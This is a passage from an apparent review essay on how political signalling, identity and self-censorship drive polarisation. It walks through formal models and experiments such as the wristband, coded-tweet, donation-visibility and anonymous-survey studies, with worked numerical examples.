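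Both types shift by the same amount, at least when the two parties are identical, so voters learn no more than they would from honest rhetoric. When the parties differ, their rhetoric can converge on economics while diverging on culture. Voters' preferences never change in this model, so campaigns can become more extreme without the electorate doing so.

### Taking sides without an audience

Voters' beliefs do change in the model of Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini (2021), in *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict*, although nobody is trying to impress anyone. Each voter belongs to an income class and to a cultural group, and identifies with one or the other depending on which conflict is stronger at the time. Their belief then becomes

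core belief + *θ* × (ingroup's average core belief − outgroup's average core belief).

Suppose progressives average 6 and conservatives 4 on a ten-point scale of support for immigration, and *θ* is 0.25. Every progressive who identifies with their cultural group, whether lukewarm or fervent, moves up by 0.5, and every conservative who identifies with theirs moves down by 0.5, which widens the gap from 2 to 3.

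The value of *θ* already includes a feedback loop. In this example, people move by a sixth of the gap they see between the groups. A gap of 2 moves each side by 0.33, which widens the gap to 2.67. A sixth of that is 0.44, so each side's total shift grows from 0.33 to 0.44, and it keeps growing until it reaches 0.5.

Bonomi and colleagues use the model to explain why Americans' disagreement about immigration, race and abortion rose sharply after 2008 while their disagreement about redistribution did not, even though inequality was growing. When cultural conflict intensifies, fewer voters identify with their class. A culturally conservative worker who loses a job to foreign competition may even want less redistribution, if the loss makes the worker identify with other conservatives instead of other workers.

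Acemoglu and colleagues explain the same turn towards culture without assuming that voters care less about economics. They cite Gallup figures showing that the share of voters who called the economy "extremely important" to their presidential vote rose from 38 per cent in 1996 to 52 per cent in 2024. This rise fits their model well, but a voter can care about the economy and still judge economic policy as a member of a cultural group.

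In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) tested the 2021 model in an online experiment with 12,960 Americans. Participants answered five economic and five cultural questions, some about policy and some about facts, such as whether income inequality had grown. They also chose which groups people like them found most threatening. The economic options included communists and billionaires who evade taxes, and the cultural options included evangelicals and the LGBTQ community.

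Before giving their views, participants in the two treatments chose an economic or a cultural enemy, described the people who shared their fear and the people they feared, and said whether they expected the two sides to disagree on each issue. The control group chose enemies after giving their views. The treated participants received no facts or arguments, but disagreement between the opposing groups was 8 to 35 per cent greater than in the control group, depending on the issue.

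Two other results are harder to explain by anger or fear, which might have made everyone's answers more extreme. People who expected little disagreement between the two sides became less polarised than similar people in the control group. People with mixed views, such as religious supporters of redistribution, moved towards whichever of their groups the treatment had brought to mind. The effects also appeared among political independents, so the treatments weren't simply reminding people of their party.

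This is good evidence that thinking about a conflict can widen disagreement, at least for the length of a survey. It doesn't rule out signalling, because someone who has just named an enemy may want to answer like a loyal member of their side, even if only a researcher will see the answer. The treatments also did more than change the order of the questions. Asking people whether two groups disagree about abortion, just before asking for their own view, may suggest that they should pick a side.

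Outside a survey, displays such as the campaign signs a voter passes on the way to work may help to make a conflict salient by reminding people of it. Signals would then be one of several triggers in this model, along with events such as a police killing or a surge in immigration. Gennaioli and Tabellini's *Identity Politics* adds another trigger, the stereotypes that parties spread to persuade voters.

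### Coherence, copying and caution

Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, also model polarisation without deliberate signals. They assign 100 simulated people to group A or group B. Each person has a network of associations, ranging from −1 to 1, between themselves, their acquaintances, the two groups and an arbitrary item, latte. At first, everyone has an association of 1 with their own group, −1 with the other group, and close to zero with everything else.

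In each step, one person observes one of another person's associations and moves their own towards it. They then adjust a related association to make their web more coherent. If two things in the web are both linked to a third, the product of those links pushes the association between the two things up or down. Say Bob opposes group B (−1) and comes to think Alice supports it (0.8). The product is −0.8, so Bob starts to dislike Alice. If this dislike reaches −0.8 and Bob thinks Alice likes latte (0.5), the product is −0.4 and Bob starts to dislike latte.

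By the end of the simulations, one group liked latte and the other disliked it. Most people's attitudes were close to 1 towards members of their own group and close to −1 towards everyone else. This division arose without an echo chamber, since people met regardless of group. Opinions of latte didn't divide along group lines if people influenced one another too weakly, moving half or less of the way towards what they observed. A very strong drive for coherence also reduced polarisation, because people made up their minds about acquaintances before learning which group they belonged to.

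Seckin and colleagues conclude that group membership, social interaction and a drive for coherence are enough to produce polarisation. But everyone in the model starts out completely opposed to the other group, and that opposition never fades. The model explains how the opposition spreads to individuals and to coffee, but not where it comes from. It also needs cues, because Bob can't dislike Alice for her politics until something she does reveals them, even though she isn't drinking latte to impress anybody.

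Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) attributes polarisation to wider contact between people. Its model extends one by Robert Axelrod, in which people tend to interact with others like themselves and copy their traits (*The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, 2025). If people meet only locally, each region develops its own culture and many disagreements cut across party lines. A Mississippi Republican, for example, may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican (University of Amsterdam, *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, 2022). Once people interact online with others far away, their differences start to line up with party.

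Copying can divide people even though it makes the copier more like the person copied. Suppose two regions differ in ten habits, and the Republicans and Democrats in each region share the local ones. An observer then can't predict someone's habits from their party. People then go online and copy members of their own party from both regions until each party is uniform. If each party settles on one of the two versions of each habit at random, the parties will differ in five of the ten habits on average, and the probability that they agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

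American data from 1952 to 2020 support part of this account. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* estimates that the sorting of attitudes by party can explain 53 to 63 per cent of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, and demographic sorting at most 2.5 per cent. This fits a model based on opinions sorting by party better than one based on demographics. The larger estimate may be too high, however, because the attitudes include feelings about social groups, which may partly measure affective polarisation itself.

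An earlier model by Törnberg and colleagues comes closer to signalling. *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (2025) reports that people in the model adapt their identities to the feedback they get from others.

Groups can also stay apart out of caution. In the model in *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (Stewart, Plotkin and McCarty, 2021), a deal with a member of one's own group always succeeds and pays 1. A deal with an outsider pays 2 if it succeeds, which happens only 60 per cent of the time, so it pays 1.2 on average. People close to insolvency can't afford a failure, so they deal with their own group.

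When the economy recovers, dealing with outsiders is again the better choice, but only if enough of them are willing. If a share *r* of them refuse, an attempted deal is worth 1.2(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than 1 once more than a sixth refuse. Each group then keeps to itself because the other does, long after the hardship has ended. Stewart and colleagues find that enough redistribution can prevent this retreat, though too little can entrench it. In their model, polarisation means that the groups avoid each other, not necessarily that they dislike each other.

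### What removing the audience would do

The models differ on what would happen if people could no longer see one another's political displays. The outcomes below follow from the models' rules, but the researchers did not simulate most of them.

| Model | What divides people | If political displays disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and Moore | They move away from neighbours who don't seem to be on their side | Political clusters wouldn't form, because people couldn't pick out their own side |
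| Sarkar and Hadfield | Extremists post and moderates don't | Opinions would stay the same, but the posts could no longer mislead observers |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Candidates try to look normal | Candidates would campaign on their real positions |
| Bonomi and colleagues | A salient conflict slants their beliefs | Nothing would change unless displays had made the conflict salient |
| Seckin and colleagues | They fit their likes and dislikes to their group | New divisions wouldn't form, but old ones would probably remain |
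| Törnberg | They copy similar people from far away | Hidden opinions and tastes couldn't spread, so sorting would slow |
| Stewart and colleagues | They avoid risky dealings with outsiders | Little would change if traits such as race still revealed people's groups |

To separate the effect of salience from that of an audience, researchers could repeat the enemy question but tell half the participants that members of their own group will see their answers, and the rest that nobody can trace theirs. If naming an enemy widens disagreement equally in both halves, salience is enough to explain the effect. If it does so only among people who expect to be seen, they are probably signalling. Other experiments remove party labels to test whether receivers respond to them.

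Other comparisons need data from outside the laboratory. If Sarkar and Hadfield are right, a representative survey should find much milder opinions than those in posts on the same subject. If Törnberg is right, wider online contact should make people's views align more closely with their party's, even if those views don't become more extreme. Stewart and colleagues' model implies that groups should withdraw from each other after a downturn and stay apart even after incomes recover.

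### Why a matching pattern is weak evidence

Models of quite different causes of polarisation can produce similar patterns. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rational social and political polarization* that even people who reason well can disagree persistently if their cognitive resources are limited. A simulated graph that resembles American survey data therefore shows only that a mechanism could have produced the data. Törnberg was similarly modest about the 2022 model, describing it to Tech Policy Press as a simulation that tries to capture a certain mechanism.

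Suppose a researcher considers a signalling model and a sorting model equally plausible, and hostility has a 90 per cent probability of rising under each. If hostility rises, the researcher learns nothing about which model is right. An observation with a probability of 90 per cent under one model and 30 per cent under the other would shift the odds to three to one in favour of the first.

Small choices in building a model can also matter more than the theory behind it, as the opposite results from Navarre's network and Pedersen and Moore's grid suggest. Navarre and colleagues point out that most models of polarisation end in a sharp split, which makes it hard to tell real causes from artefacts of the model. They propose starting with a network that doesn't split and changing its conditions systematically. This could show which conditions divide the simulated people, but researchers would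 still have to find out which of those conditions hold in real politics.

Polarisation may also have several causes at once, and *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* criticises Törnberg's models for leaving some of them out. Suppose party badges and economic caution were each enough to keep two groups apart. If everyone stopped wearing badges, the groups would still stay apart, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that badges could never have divided them. To test whether badges alone can divide people, the researcher would need a place where people display their party but have no economic reason to avoid each other.

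## Experiments on how people adjust displays to an audience

Researchers would struggle to find a place where people display their party but have no economic reason to avoid each other. They can more easily test whether people change their displays for different audiences, because they can vary who is watching or who people think is watching.

### A wristband and the dormitory next door

In one of the seven studies in *Who Drives Divergence?* (Berger and Heath, 2008), some students gave up a charity wristband after a "nerdy" dormitory adopted it. Research assistants went door to door at Stanford University, asking for donations to a cancer charity and giving out yellow wristbands in return. They gave bands to 38 students in the target dormitory and 38 in a control dormitory across campus. A week later, they gave 36 more to a dormitory whose residents had signed up for extra academic activities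 and were known as the campus "geeks". These residents lived across a courtyard from the target dormitory and shared its dining hall, so the target students had many chances to notice them wearing the bands.

Before and after the geeks got the bands, other assistants asked residents of the first and control dormitories whether they had worn the band in the past two days. The assistants said they were running a survey about attitudes and possessions. The number of wearers fell by 32 per cent in the first dormitory, which was next door to the geeks, and by 6 per cent in the control dormitory, where residents had had just as long to get bored with the band.

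These percentages describe very few people. They and the published test statistic are consistent with a fall from 19 wearers to 13 in the first dormitory and from 17 to 16 in the control. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the geeks had no effect, was 0.05. If one more student in the first dormitory had kept the band on, it would have been about 0.10. Berger and Heath also acknowledge that students may have dropped the band simply because too many people around them had one. To rule this out, they would have needed another dormitory whose neighbours took up the band but weren't geeks.

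### Misidentification or dislike

Students might drop a wristband because they dislike its new wearers, or because they don't want strangers to mistake them for one. On average, residents of the first dormitory neither liked nor disliked the geeks, but they rated the geeks as less similar to themselves than residents of other dormitories were (3.0 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Berger and Heath therefore suspected that the students feared being mistaken for geeks.

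They tested this better in an experiment on junk food. People who avoid a group's habits out of dislike should do so even when alone, while those who fear being mistaken for members should do so only when others can see them. Some of the 76 undergraduates read an article claiming that undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus. Others read the same claim about graduate students, whom undergraduates generally liked but saw as different from themselves, and a control group read nothing about junk food. In what seemed to be a separate study, they all then chose between pairs of products, such as an apple and a brownie, and took one of their choices home. Half chose alone, and the rest chose in front of other participants, expecting to meet someone who had formed an impression of them from their choices.

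In public, students who had read an article about graduate students chose less junk food than those who had read one about undergraduates, but the article made no detectable difference to choices made in private. Fear of misidentification predicts this pattern, though the p-value for the contrast between public and private choices was again 0.05.

The other five studies used questionnaires, and dislike did matter in one of them. Berger and Heath asked 34 students to imagine that another group had started using a catchphrase that only they and their friends had used. For 14 of the 15 groups, including janitors and middle managers, the students said they would then use it less. Dislike of a group predicted this about as well as dissimilarity did. But when 163 adults from across the United States named an outgroup themselves, such as Republicans, jocks or the upper class, dislike predicted nothing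 beyond what dissimilarity already explained. The link with dissimilarity largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how bad people thought it would be to be mistaken for a member.

How much people minded being copied also depended heavily on what was copied. In a study of 132 students, the average student would have given up a hairstyle once 54 per cent of business executives had copied it, but not until 71 per cent of Princeton students had. They would have kept their brand of dish soap, which few people use to judge a stranger, even if every executive used it. Dislike of executives alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because it ought to make the soap less attractive too.

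Hostility may still add to the effect, and people's motive matters when trying to get both sides to adopt something useful. For example, making hybrid cars less recognisable could persuade drivers who fear being taken for environmentalists, but perhaps not those who dislike environmentalists.

### Coded tweets, or no tweets

A person facing a hostile audience can also switch to a code that the audience won't recognise. To test whether people do this, van der Does and colleagues first had to find some covert signals, which is difficult because such signals are by definition ones that outsiders tend to miss.

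They collected 5,215 tweets that politically engaged Twitter users had posted in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They then recruited 1,992 raters from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right, who guessed the politics of each tweet's author and reported how negatively they felt about the tweet. A tweet counted as covert if the far wing of the author's own side recognised its political content while moderates saw nothing partisan in it and took no offence. It counted as overt if all the groups recognised it and the two sides felt very differently about it. This left 164 candidates, from which the researchers used their own judgement to pick 20 covert and 20 overt tweets for each side. (They later reclassified two of the covert ones as neither.)

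"Covert" here mainly means hidden from moderates. Van der Does and colleagues expected committed opponents to recognise the coded signals, because such people are always watching for signs of the other side.

In the experiment, 481 participants each chose tweets from their own side's 40 to share with an audience of ten other participants. They did this eight times, once for each combination of the number of outsiders in the audience (one, four, six or nine) and the cost of a dislike (half a cent or a cent). For some participants, chosen at random, the outsiders came from the opposing political side. For the others, the outsiders came from the rival wing of their own side, so a moderate on the left, for example, had outsiders from the far left.

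As the number of opponents rose from one to nine, participants shared an average of 0.73 more covert tweets (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99) but 5.38 fewer tweets in total (4.72 to 6.04 fewer), so they must have shared about six fewer overt tweets. A researcher who counted only covert remarks in real conversations would miss most of this adjustment, because it consists mainly of people making fewer overt remarks.

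The payment rule makes it uncertain whether the results show that people prefer silence to code. Each audience member earned or cost the participant money depending on whether they liked or disliked most of the tweets shared, not each tweet separately. Suppose a participant shares ten overt tweets and three covert ones with an opponent who dislikes only the overt ones. The opponent dislikes ten of the 13, so the participant loses money. If the participant drops eight of the overt tweets, the opponent dislikes only two of the remaining five, and the participant loses nothing. The selection is then shorter and has a larger share of covert tweets, even though the participant added none. Paying for each tweet separately would show more clearly how often people choose silence for its own sake.

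Silence was the best choice in the payoff model when nine of the ten listeners were opponents, so participants who withdrew most of their open statements acted sensibly.

The number of outsiders had no effect on covert sharing when they came from the rival wing of the same side. The data favoured no effect by about 43 to one. However, most of the tweets were about disputes with the other party, so a moderate and a radical on the same side could both enjoy them. Tweets about a bitter primary contest might have given a different result. Alqabandi (2025), in *Partisan pressure and algorithmic promises*, calls self-censorship within political groups "understudied", and detecting it may require quite different messages.

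The cost of a dislike made no clear difference either, but the higher cost could add at most 20 cents to a participant's losses. This result is weak evidence of how people behave when they could lose a friend or a job.

Van der Does and colleagues also point out that participants may have been trying to earn as much as possible, without caring about their political identity. If so, the experiment shows that people know how to tailor a political message, but not how much they want their opponents' approval when they aren't paid to win it.

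### Donations that neighbours can look up

Campaign donors in the United States give their own money, and their neighbours can look up the donations. Campaigns have to report anyone who gives more than 200 dollars, and the Federal Election Commission puts the donor's name, address and chosen candidate online. In a survey of donors, 86 per cent agreed that contributions were a matter of public record, but 40 per cent thought most of their neighbours believed them to be confidential.

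Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017), in *Partisan Interactions*, used this gap to change how exposed donors felt. In May 2012 they sent letters to 91,998 people who had recently given to a presidential campaign, and the main test of visibility used data on 32,070 of them. All the letters in this test listed the recipient's donation alongside those of the five nearest donors and explained how to search the public records. One version said, truthfully, that no other household in the area had received such a letter, and the other said, also truthfully, that other households nearby had. Only recipients of the second version therefore had new reason to think that their neighbours might look them up.

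The researchers then used the public records to track each person's donations until the end of the year. The table shows the effect of the second version, compared with the first, in an area where 75 per cent of donors support the same party.

| | Supporters of the local minority party | Supporters of the local majority party |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average amount given | −$53 | +$19 |
| Change in the chance of giving again | −1.9 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |
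| Estimated change in the amount among people who read the letter | −41% | +15% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | −80% to −2% | −6% to +36% |

The estimates in the last two rows are larger because most people throw away unsolicited mail. Perez-Truglia and Cruces estimated from a later survey that only 21.5 per cent of recipients had read the letter. The survey figures they print suggest nearer 18 per cent, which would raise both estimates by about a fifth. The intervals, calculated from their published standard errors, are wide, and the increase among majority supporters, taken alone, could be due to chance.

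The contrast between friendly and hostile areas is better evidence. The effect of visibility on donations would be about 144 dollars higher in an area with only allies than in one with only opponents (95 per cent interval roughly 25 to 262). Donors who wanted to look rich or public-spirited should have given more wherever neighbours could see them, so these motives can't explain why people surrounded by opponents gave less.

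Donors were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, so those who live among opponents may differ from other donors in other ways. But the effect of visibility didn't depend on how many neighbours shared the recipient's race, or on how many were poor. A placebo letter about the legal limits on donations also produced no difference between friendly and hostile areas.

In a separate test, Perez-Truglia and Cruces varied what donors saw of other people's gifts. These letters listed nine nearby donors, chosen so that the amounts and parties varied at random. For each extra 100 dollars in the average gift from their own side, recipients gave 2.95 dollars more (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 5.83). The size of the other side's gifts made almost no difference, though it should have if donations were an arms race. Recipients also gave somewhat less when the list contained more donors from their own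 party, perhaps because they felt the campaign needed them less.

### When people think the audience agrees with them

The letter experiment changed donors' sense of being watched, while their neighbours' politics stayed the same. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) also changed what people believed about their neighbours' politics.

They recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area in 2018. In the 2016 election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Half the participants read the first fact and half read the second. The researchers then offered each of them a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants to reduce both legal and illegal immigration. The researchers paid for the donation, so anyone who refused gave up a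 free dollar.

All participants learned that a website would publish the results for other people from the area to see. Half read that it would show only percentages. The others read that it would show their individual decisions, and that the survey company already had their names and email addresses. In fact, the website never identified anyone.

| What participants read about 2016 | Donated when the decision seemed private | Donated when it seemed public |
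|---|---|---|
| Clinton won Pittsburgh's county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

After reading that Clinton had won, participants were about 10 percentage points less likely to donate in public than in private (95 per cent interval 4 to 16). After reading that Trump had won, they were no less likely to donate in public. The difference between the two effects was 12 points (3 to 21). So being seen discouraged people from donating only when they had reason to think that the people watching would disapprove.

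Bursztyn and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with two strongly anti-immigration statements. The average guess was 42.6 per cent among those who had read about Clinton's victory and 50.1 per cent among those who had read about Trump's. This fits the idea that the news changed what people believed about their audience, but participants guessed after deciding whether to donate, and that decision may have influenced their guesses.

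Private donations hardly changed, which suggests that the news about Trump emboldened people who already opposed immigration rather than converting anyone. But the interval around the private difference runs from about −6 to +7 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in private behaviour. The main experiment also can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one, because every participant read about a victory by one candidate or the other. An earlier online experiment by the same researchers, from the weeks around the 2016 election, points to the first explanation. Participants were initially reluctant to donate when a surveyor could see their decision, but this reluctance disappeared after Trump won.

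Observers seem to take this kind of pressure into account. In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,830 Democrats to divide two dollars between themselves and someone who had donated to the anti-immigration group. The Democrats gave more if the person had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won than if the donation was private or the area had voted for Clinton. They may have reasoned, like the observers in signalling models, that a public donor among Trump voters might have donated only to fit in.

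The Democrats may have judged the donors too kindly, though. Public donations in the Trump condition exceeded private ones by only two percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that anyone in Pittsburgh donated just to please their neighbours.

### Friendly audiences online

The Pittsburgh experiment removed people's reluctance to speak without making them noticeably keener to speak in public than in private. On social media, where likes and replies reward popular posts, a friendly audience may also make people keener to speak. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combined a field study of news-sharing on Twitter (1,308 participants) with two online experiments (1,735 and 1,637). They conclude that people's belief that their audience shares their politics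 is a key driver of partisan sharing. Earlier research had emphasised people's wish to promote their own convictions or identity.

The left and right may not respond equally to their audience. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of Reddit posts in which right-leaning users moralised more about politics when surrounded by allies, while the tone of left-leaning users stayed steady. Reddit users choose their own forums, and some forums may discuss topics that invite moral language, so the audience may not explain the difference. In the tweet experiment, where the researchers set the audience, participants in all four political groups shared a larger proportion of covert tweets as the number of opponents grew. Far-right participants adjusted less than those on the moderate right.

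Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, ran a similar comparison with software agents that each used a language model to play a fictional resident of Los Angeles. The agents could repost a political video meant to provoke outrage, repost something harmless such as cake decorating, or do nothing. Agents with a social life, which included a long conversation on a first date each day, reposted the political video in 42 per cent of choices, compared with 29 per cent for agents without one.

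The socially active agents also saw reactions to their posts, such as likes and lost followers, and learned what their dates had shared, so they may have been copying others as much as trying to impress them. The finding also doesn't establish that people would respond in the same way or for the same reasons. Language models are trained on a lot of human writing about people who show off their politics, and they may reproduce that behaviour without the motives behind it.

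### A more divided map of donors

Perez-Truglia and Cruces come closest of these researchers to measuring an effect on polarisation. They measured how much the Democratic share of donors varied between areas. The standard deviation of this share was 0.170 in 2012, and they calculate that it would have been 0.142 if neighbours couldn't see one another's donations. By this estimate, visibility increased geographic polarisation among donors by 20 per cent.

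The estimate assumes that the letter doubled the visibility of donations, which nobody measured. The effect on the map would be about 40 per cent if the letter increased visibility by half as much, and about 10 per cent if it increased visibility by twice as much.

Suppose 75 Republicans and 25 Democrats in an area would donate if nobody could see who donated. Under the same assumption about visibility, the estimates imply that about 84 Republicans and 21 Democrats would donate if their neighbours could look up who donated. The Republican share of donors would rise from 75 to 80 per cent, making the area look more Republican than it is, even though nobody had changed party, moved house or come to dislike the other side.

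This appearance could reinforce itself. If residents judge local opinion by who donates, the remaining Democrats will feel more outnumbered than they are, and the Pittsburgh results suggest that such beliefs affect what people are willing to do in public. More Democrats might then stop donating, which would make the area look even more Republican. No one has tested the whole loop, and even if it exists, it could widen the gap between people's public behaviour and their private opinions without changing those opinions.

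The experiments also provide little evidence on how long such changes last. In the months after 1 September 2012, the effect of visibility on the gap between friendly and hostile areas was 73 per cent smaller than in the months before, although the evidence for this decline is itself borderline. The participants in Pittsburgh made their decision minutes after reading about the election. In the wristband study, the second survey came less than a week after the geeks received their bands.

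Testing whether visible donations make people dislike the other party would require changing what whole neighbourhoods see. Perez-Truglia and Cruces sent the letters that tested visibility to at most three households in each area, far too few to do this. A larger experiment could send most residents of some areas letters explaining how to look up their neighbours' donations, send none to other areas, and ask people in both how they feel about the other party before the letters arrive and a year after the election.

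## Stated beliefs as signals, and surveys that test their sincerity

People can state opinions they don't hold, so listeners have to judge whether a speaker is sincere. Someone who says that Democrats stole the 2020 election may believe it, or may only want to sound like a loyal Republican. People who want to belong might say things they don't believe or hide what they do believe. They might also come to believe whatever marks them as loyal. The two sides may be closer than they sound if people mostly misreport their opinions, but if they mostly believe what they say, the disagreement will also affect how they vote.

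### Why loyal members keep quiet

*Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), by the economist Glenn Loury, explains why people who share their community's values may still hide their doubts about its policies. When someone makes a political argument, listeners ask both whether it is true and what type of person would say it. This is sensible, because a speaker with different aims may be trying to manipulate them.

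The members most faithful to a community's values usually also most want to stay in good standing. If the community shuns people who say offensive things, these members have the most to lose by saying them. A listener who hears someone say them anyway can infer that the speaker is probably less faithful than most. In Loury's account, speaking out reveals disloyalty because disloyal people lose less by it, much as schooling reveals ability in Spence's model because it is less of a burden for able people.

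One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign for trade sanctions against South Africa. Suppose a university has 100 professors, of whom 90 abhor apartheid and ten don't care about it. Thirty of the 90 oppose sanctions because they doubt that sanctions would help black South Africans, and all ten of the indifferent professors oppose them too. If all 40 spoke up, three quarters of the critics of sanctions would abhor apartheid. But suppose fear of ostracism silences 28 of the 30 and only four of the ten. Then only two of the eight remaining critics abhor apartheid, so listeners have good reason to suspect that a critic doesn't care about it. That suspicion gives those two another reason to keep quiet.

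This suspicion sometimes falls even on people whose well-known record should protect them. Helen Suzman had fought apartheid for a lifetime, yet Loury writes that American activists didn't take her opposition to sanctions seriously. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech about the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. He condemned the violence but also said, in a matter-of-fact tone, that many Germans had admired Hitler and resented Jews. Jenninger had long opposed Nazism, and nobody accused him of antisemitism. Loury concedes that the case doesn't quite fit the theory, and suggests that some people may have wanted to punish Jenninger so that real neo-Nazis wouldn't feel freer to speak. If so, people sometimes enforce a taboo even when they have nothing to learn about the speaker.

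### An opinion with two possible explanations

Opponents of sanctions could have had bad values or merely a different view of the facts. Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, builds a signalling game around this ambiguity, with affirmative action as its main example. A racist opposes affirmative action whatever the facts are. An egalitarian may support it if they think minorities still suffer discrimination, and oppose it if they think discrimination has ended. Nobody wants to look racist, but people also dislike saying what they don't think. Someone who expresses an opinion gets

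*g*(*b*) + *λ* × *h*(*q*).

Here *b* is the probability listeners assign to the speaker being an egalitarian, and *q* is the speaker's own confidence in the opinion they express. Both *g* and *h* are increasing functions, and *λ* is the weight people give to authenticity (unrelated to the *λ* in the fashion model).

Suppose the payoff is *b* + 0.6*q*. A community has 80 egalitarians and 20 racists, and 20 of the egalitarians are virtually certain that discrimination has ended. Those 20 and the racists, 40 people in all, privately oppose affirmative action. The table shows the payoff to one of them from speaking for or against it.

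| Norm | Payoff for supporting it in public | Payoff for opposing it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: everybody supports it | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Lax: all 40 private opponents say so | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

Under the strict norm, everyone voices support, so listeners learn nothing from it and give each supporter the average chance of being an egalitarian, 0.8. Nobody dissents because listeners would take a lone dissenter for a racist, since racists are the most certain of their opposition. Under the lax norm, half the dissenters are egalitarians, so listeners give a dissenter a 0.5 chance of being one, which is enough to make honesty worthwhile. Both norms are stable, so two communities with identical opinions could end up with different norms.

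Golman finds that two norms can coexist only if a person needs both the right values and the right factual belief to hold the popular opinion sincerely. When either is enough, there is a single equilibrium. For example, a member of a church might favour a religious practice out of devotion, or only because they think God punishes people who neglect it.

Dissent becomes easier under the lax norm when more people have good values. If the community had 36 racists and 64 egalitarians, and a quarter of the egalitarians again believed that discrimination had ended, only 16 of the 52 dissenters would be egalitarians. Opposing affirmative action would then have a payoff of 0.91, less than the 1 for supporting it, and the lax norm would break down. Under the strict norm, by contrast, conformity earns more esteem when most people are egalitarians, so a virtuous community can also be stuck with a rule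 that nobody may disagree.

The game also suggests how norms of speech could lead to hostility. Golman assumes, rather than derives, that people adopt whichever view of their neighbours flatters them, provided it fits what they see. Under the lax norm, everyone sees 60 supporters and 40 opponents. Supporters can tell themselves that all 40 opponents are racists, which makes it easier to dismiss what the opponents say about the facts. The opponents, including the 20 who are racists, can insist that nobody is racist and that the argument is purely about facts. Both views are wrong, although they fit the numbers. Supporters who despise racists would then also despise the 20 opponents who aren't racists and share their values. With this assumption, the model can explain why one side's opinion of the other gets worse, which most of the signalling models so far cannot.

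### What students say when others may see

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared students' public and private answers to find out how far people misreport their views. According to *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary from Bocconi University, the students attended two liberal University of California campuses, Santa Barbara and San Diego. They rated from 0 to 10 their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects, including the removal of Confederate statues, illegal immigration and transgender women in women's sports. A random half were guaranteed anonymity, while the other half saw hints that other students might see their answers.

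Students gave more socially acceptable answers when they thought others might see them. In Braghieri's 2021 draft, which covers only Santa Barbara, the average shift was a modest 0.24 standard deviations, but moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

Listeners can sometimes correct for a shift in what people say. If every student adds two points to their real opinion, a listener can subtract two and recover it. But if only half of them add two points, the listener can't tell whether a stated 7 is a real 7 or a real 5. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and distinguishes it from pooling, where people with different opinions give the same popular answer. Either can destroy information even if listeners know exactly how people behave.

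Nobody can observe a student's real opinion, so Braghieri measured the loss of information indirectly. According to the 2021 draft, the students' answers should help to predict their personal characteristics and the choices they made when something was at stake. In the published study, public answers were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than private ones. These figures may understate the loss, because some students may have distrusted the guarantee of anonymity and censored themselves in private too.

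Braghieri paid other students for accurate predictions of the results. According to the draft, they predicted the average shift fairly well, but not who shifted. Most did not foresee that political ideology mattered most, and many wrongly expected white and male students to shift more than others. The forecasters also greatly overestimated how much public agreement with a statement revealed about a student's ideology. A conservative who goes along with the majority may therefore be mistaken for a liberal, and other conservatives on campus will think they have fewer allies than they do. Loury warns in a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, that apparent consensus "can lose its epistemic meaning" when many people respond to such incentives.

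On these campuses, self-censorship made students look less divided than they were. In Loury's 1994 essay, it has the opposite effect. Moderates who don't want to be mistaken for zealots withdraw from a debate, which leaves the public argument more polarised than public opinion, as in Sarkar and Hadfield's model. The two accounts are compatible if the effect depends on how many audiences there are. Suppose liberals privately average 8 on some scale and conservatives 5. On a liberal campus, conservatives might say 6, which shrinks the visible gap from 3 to 2. If each group talks mainly to its own side, conservatives might say 4 and liberals 9, which widens the visible gap to 5 although nobody's opinion has changed.

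### Believing what marks one as loyal

The philosopher Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, argues that beliefs themselves can come to work as signals. People constantly work out what others believe and draw further conclusions from it. In the United States, for example, someone who learns that a neighbour denies climate change can guess that the neighbour is a Republican. A person who sincerely holds a belief also doesn't have to remember to keep pretending to hold it.

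According to Funkhouser, beliefs can become signals only if they differ between people, others can detect them, and they convey something others care about, such as whether to trust the believer. Beliefs that bring a favourable response must also spread or persist, whether through biological evolution, culture or individual learning. Nobody has to plan this, and a teenager who gets nods for one view of the climate and silence for another may drift towards the first without noticing.

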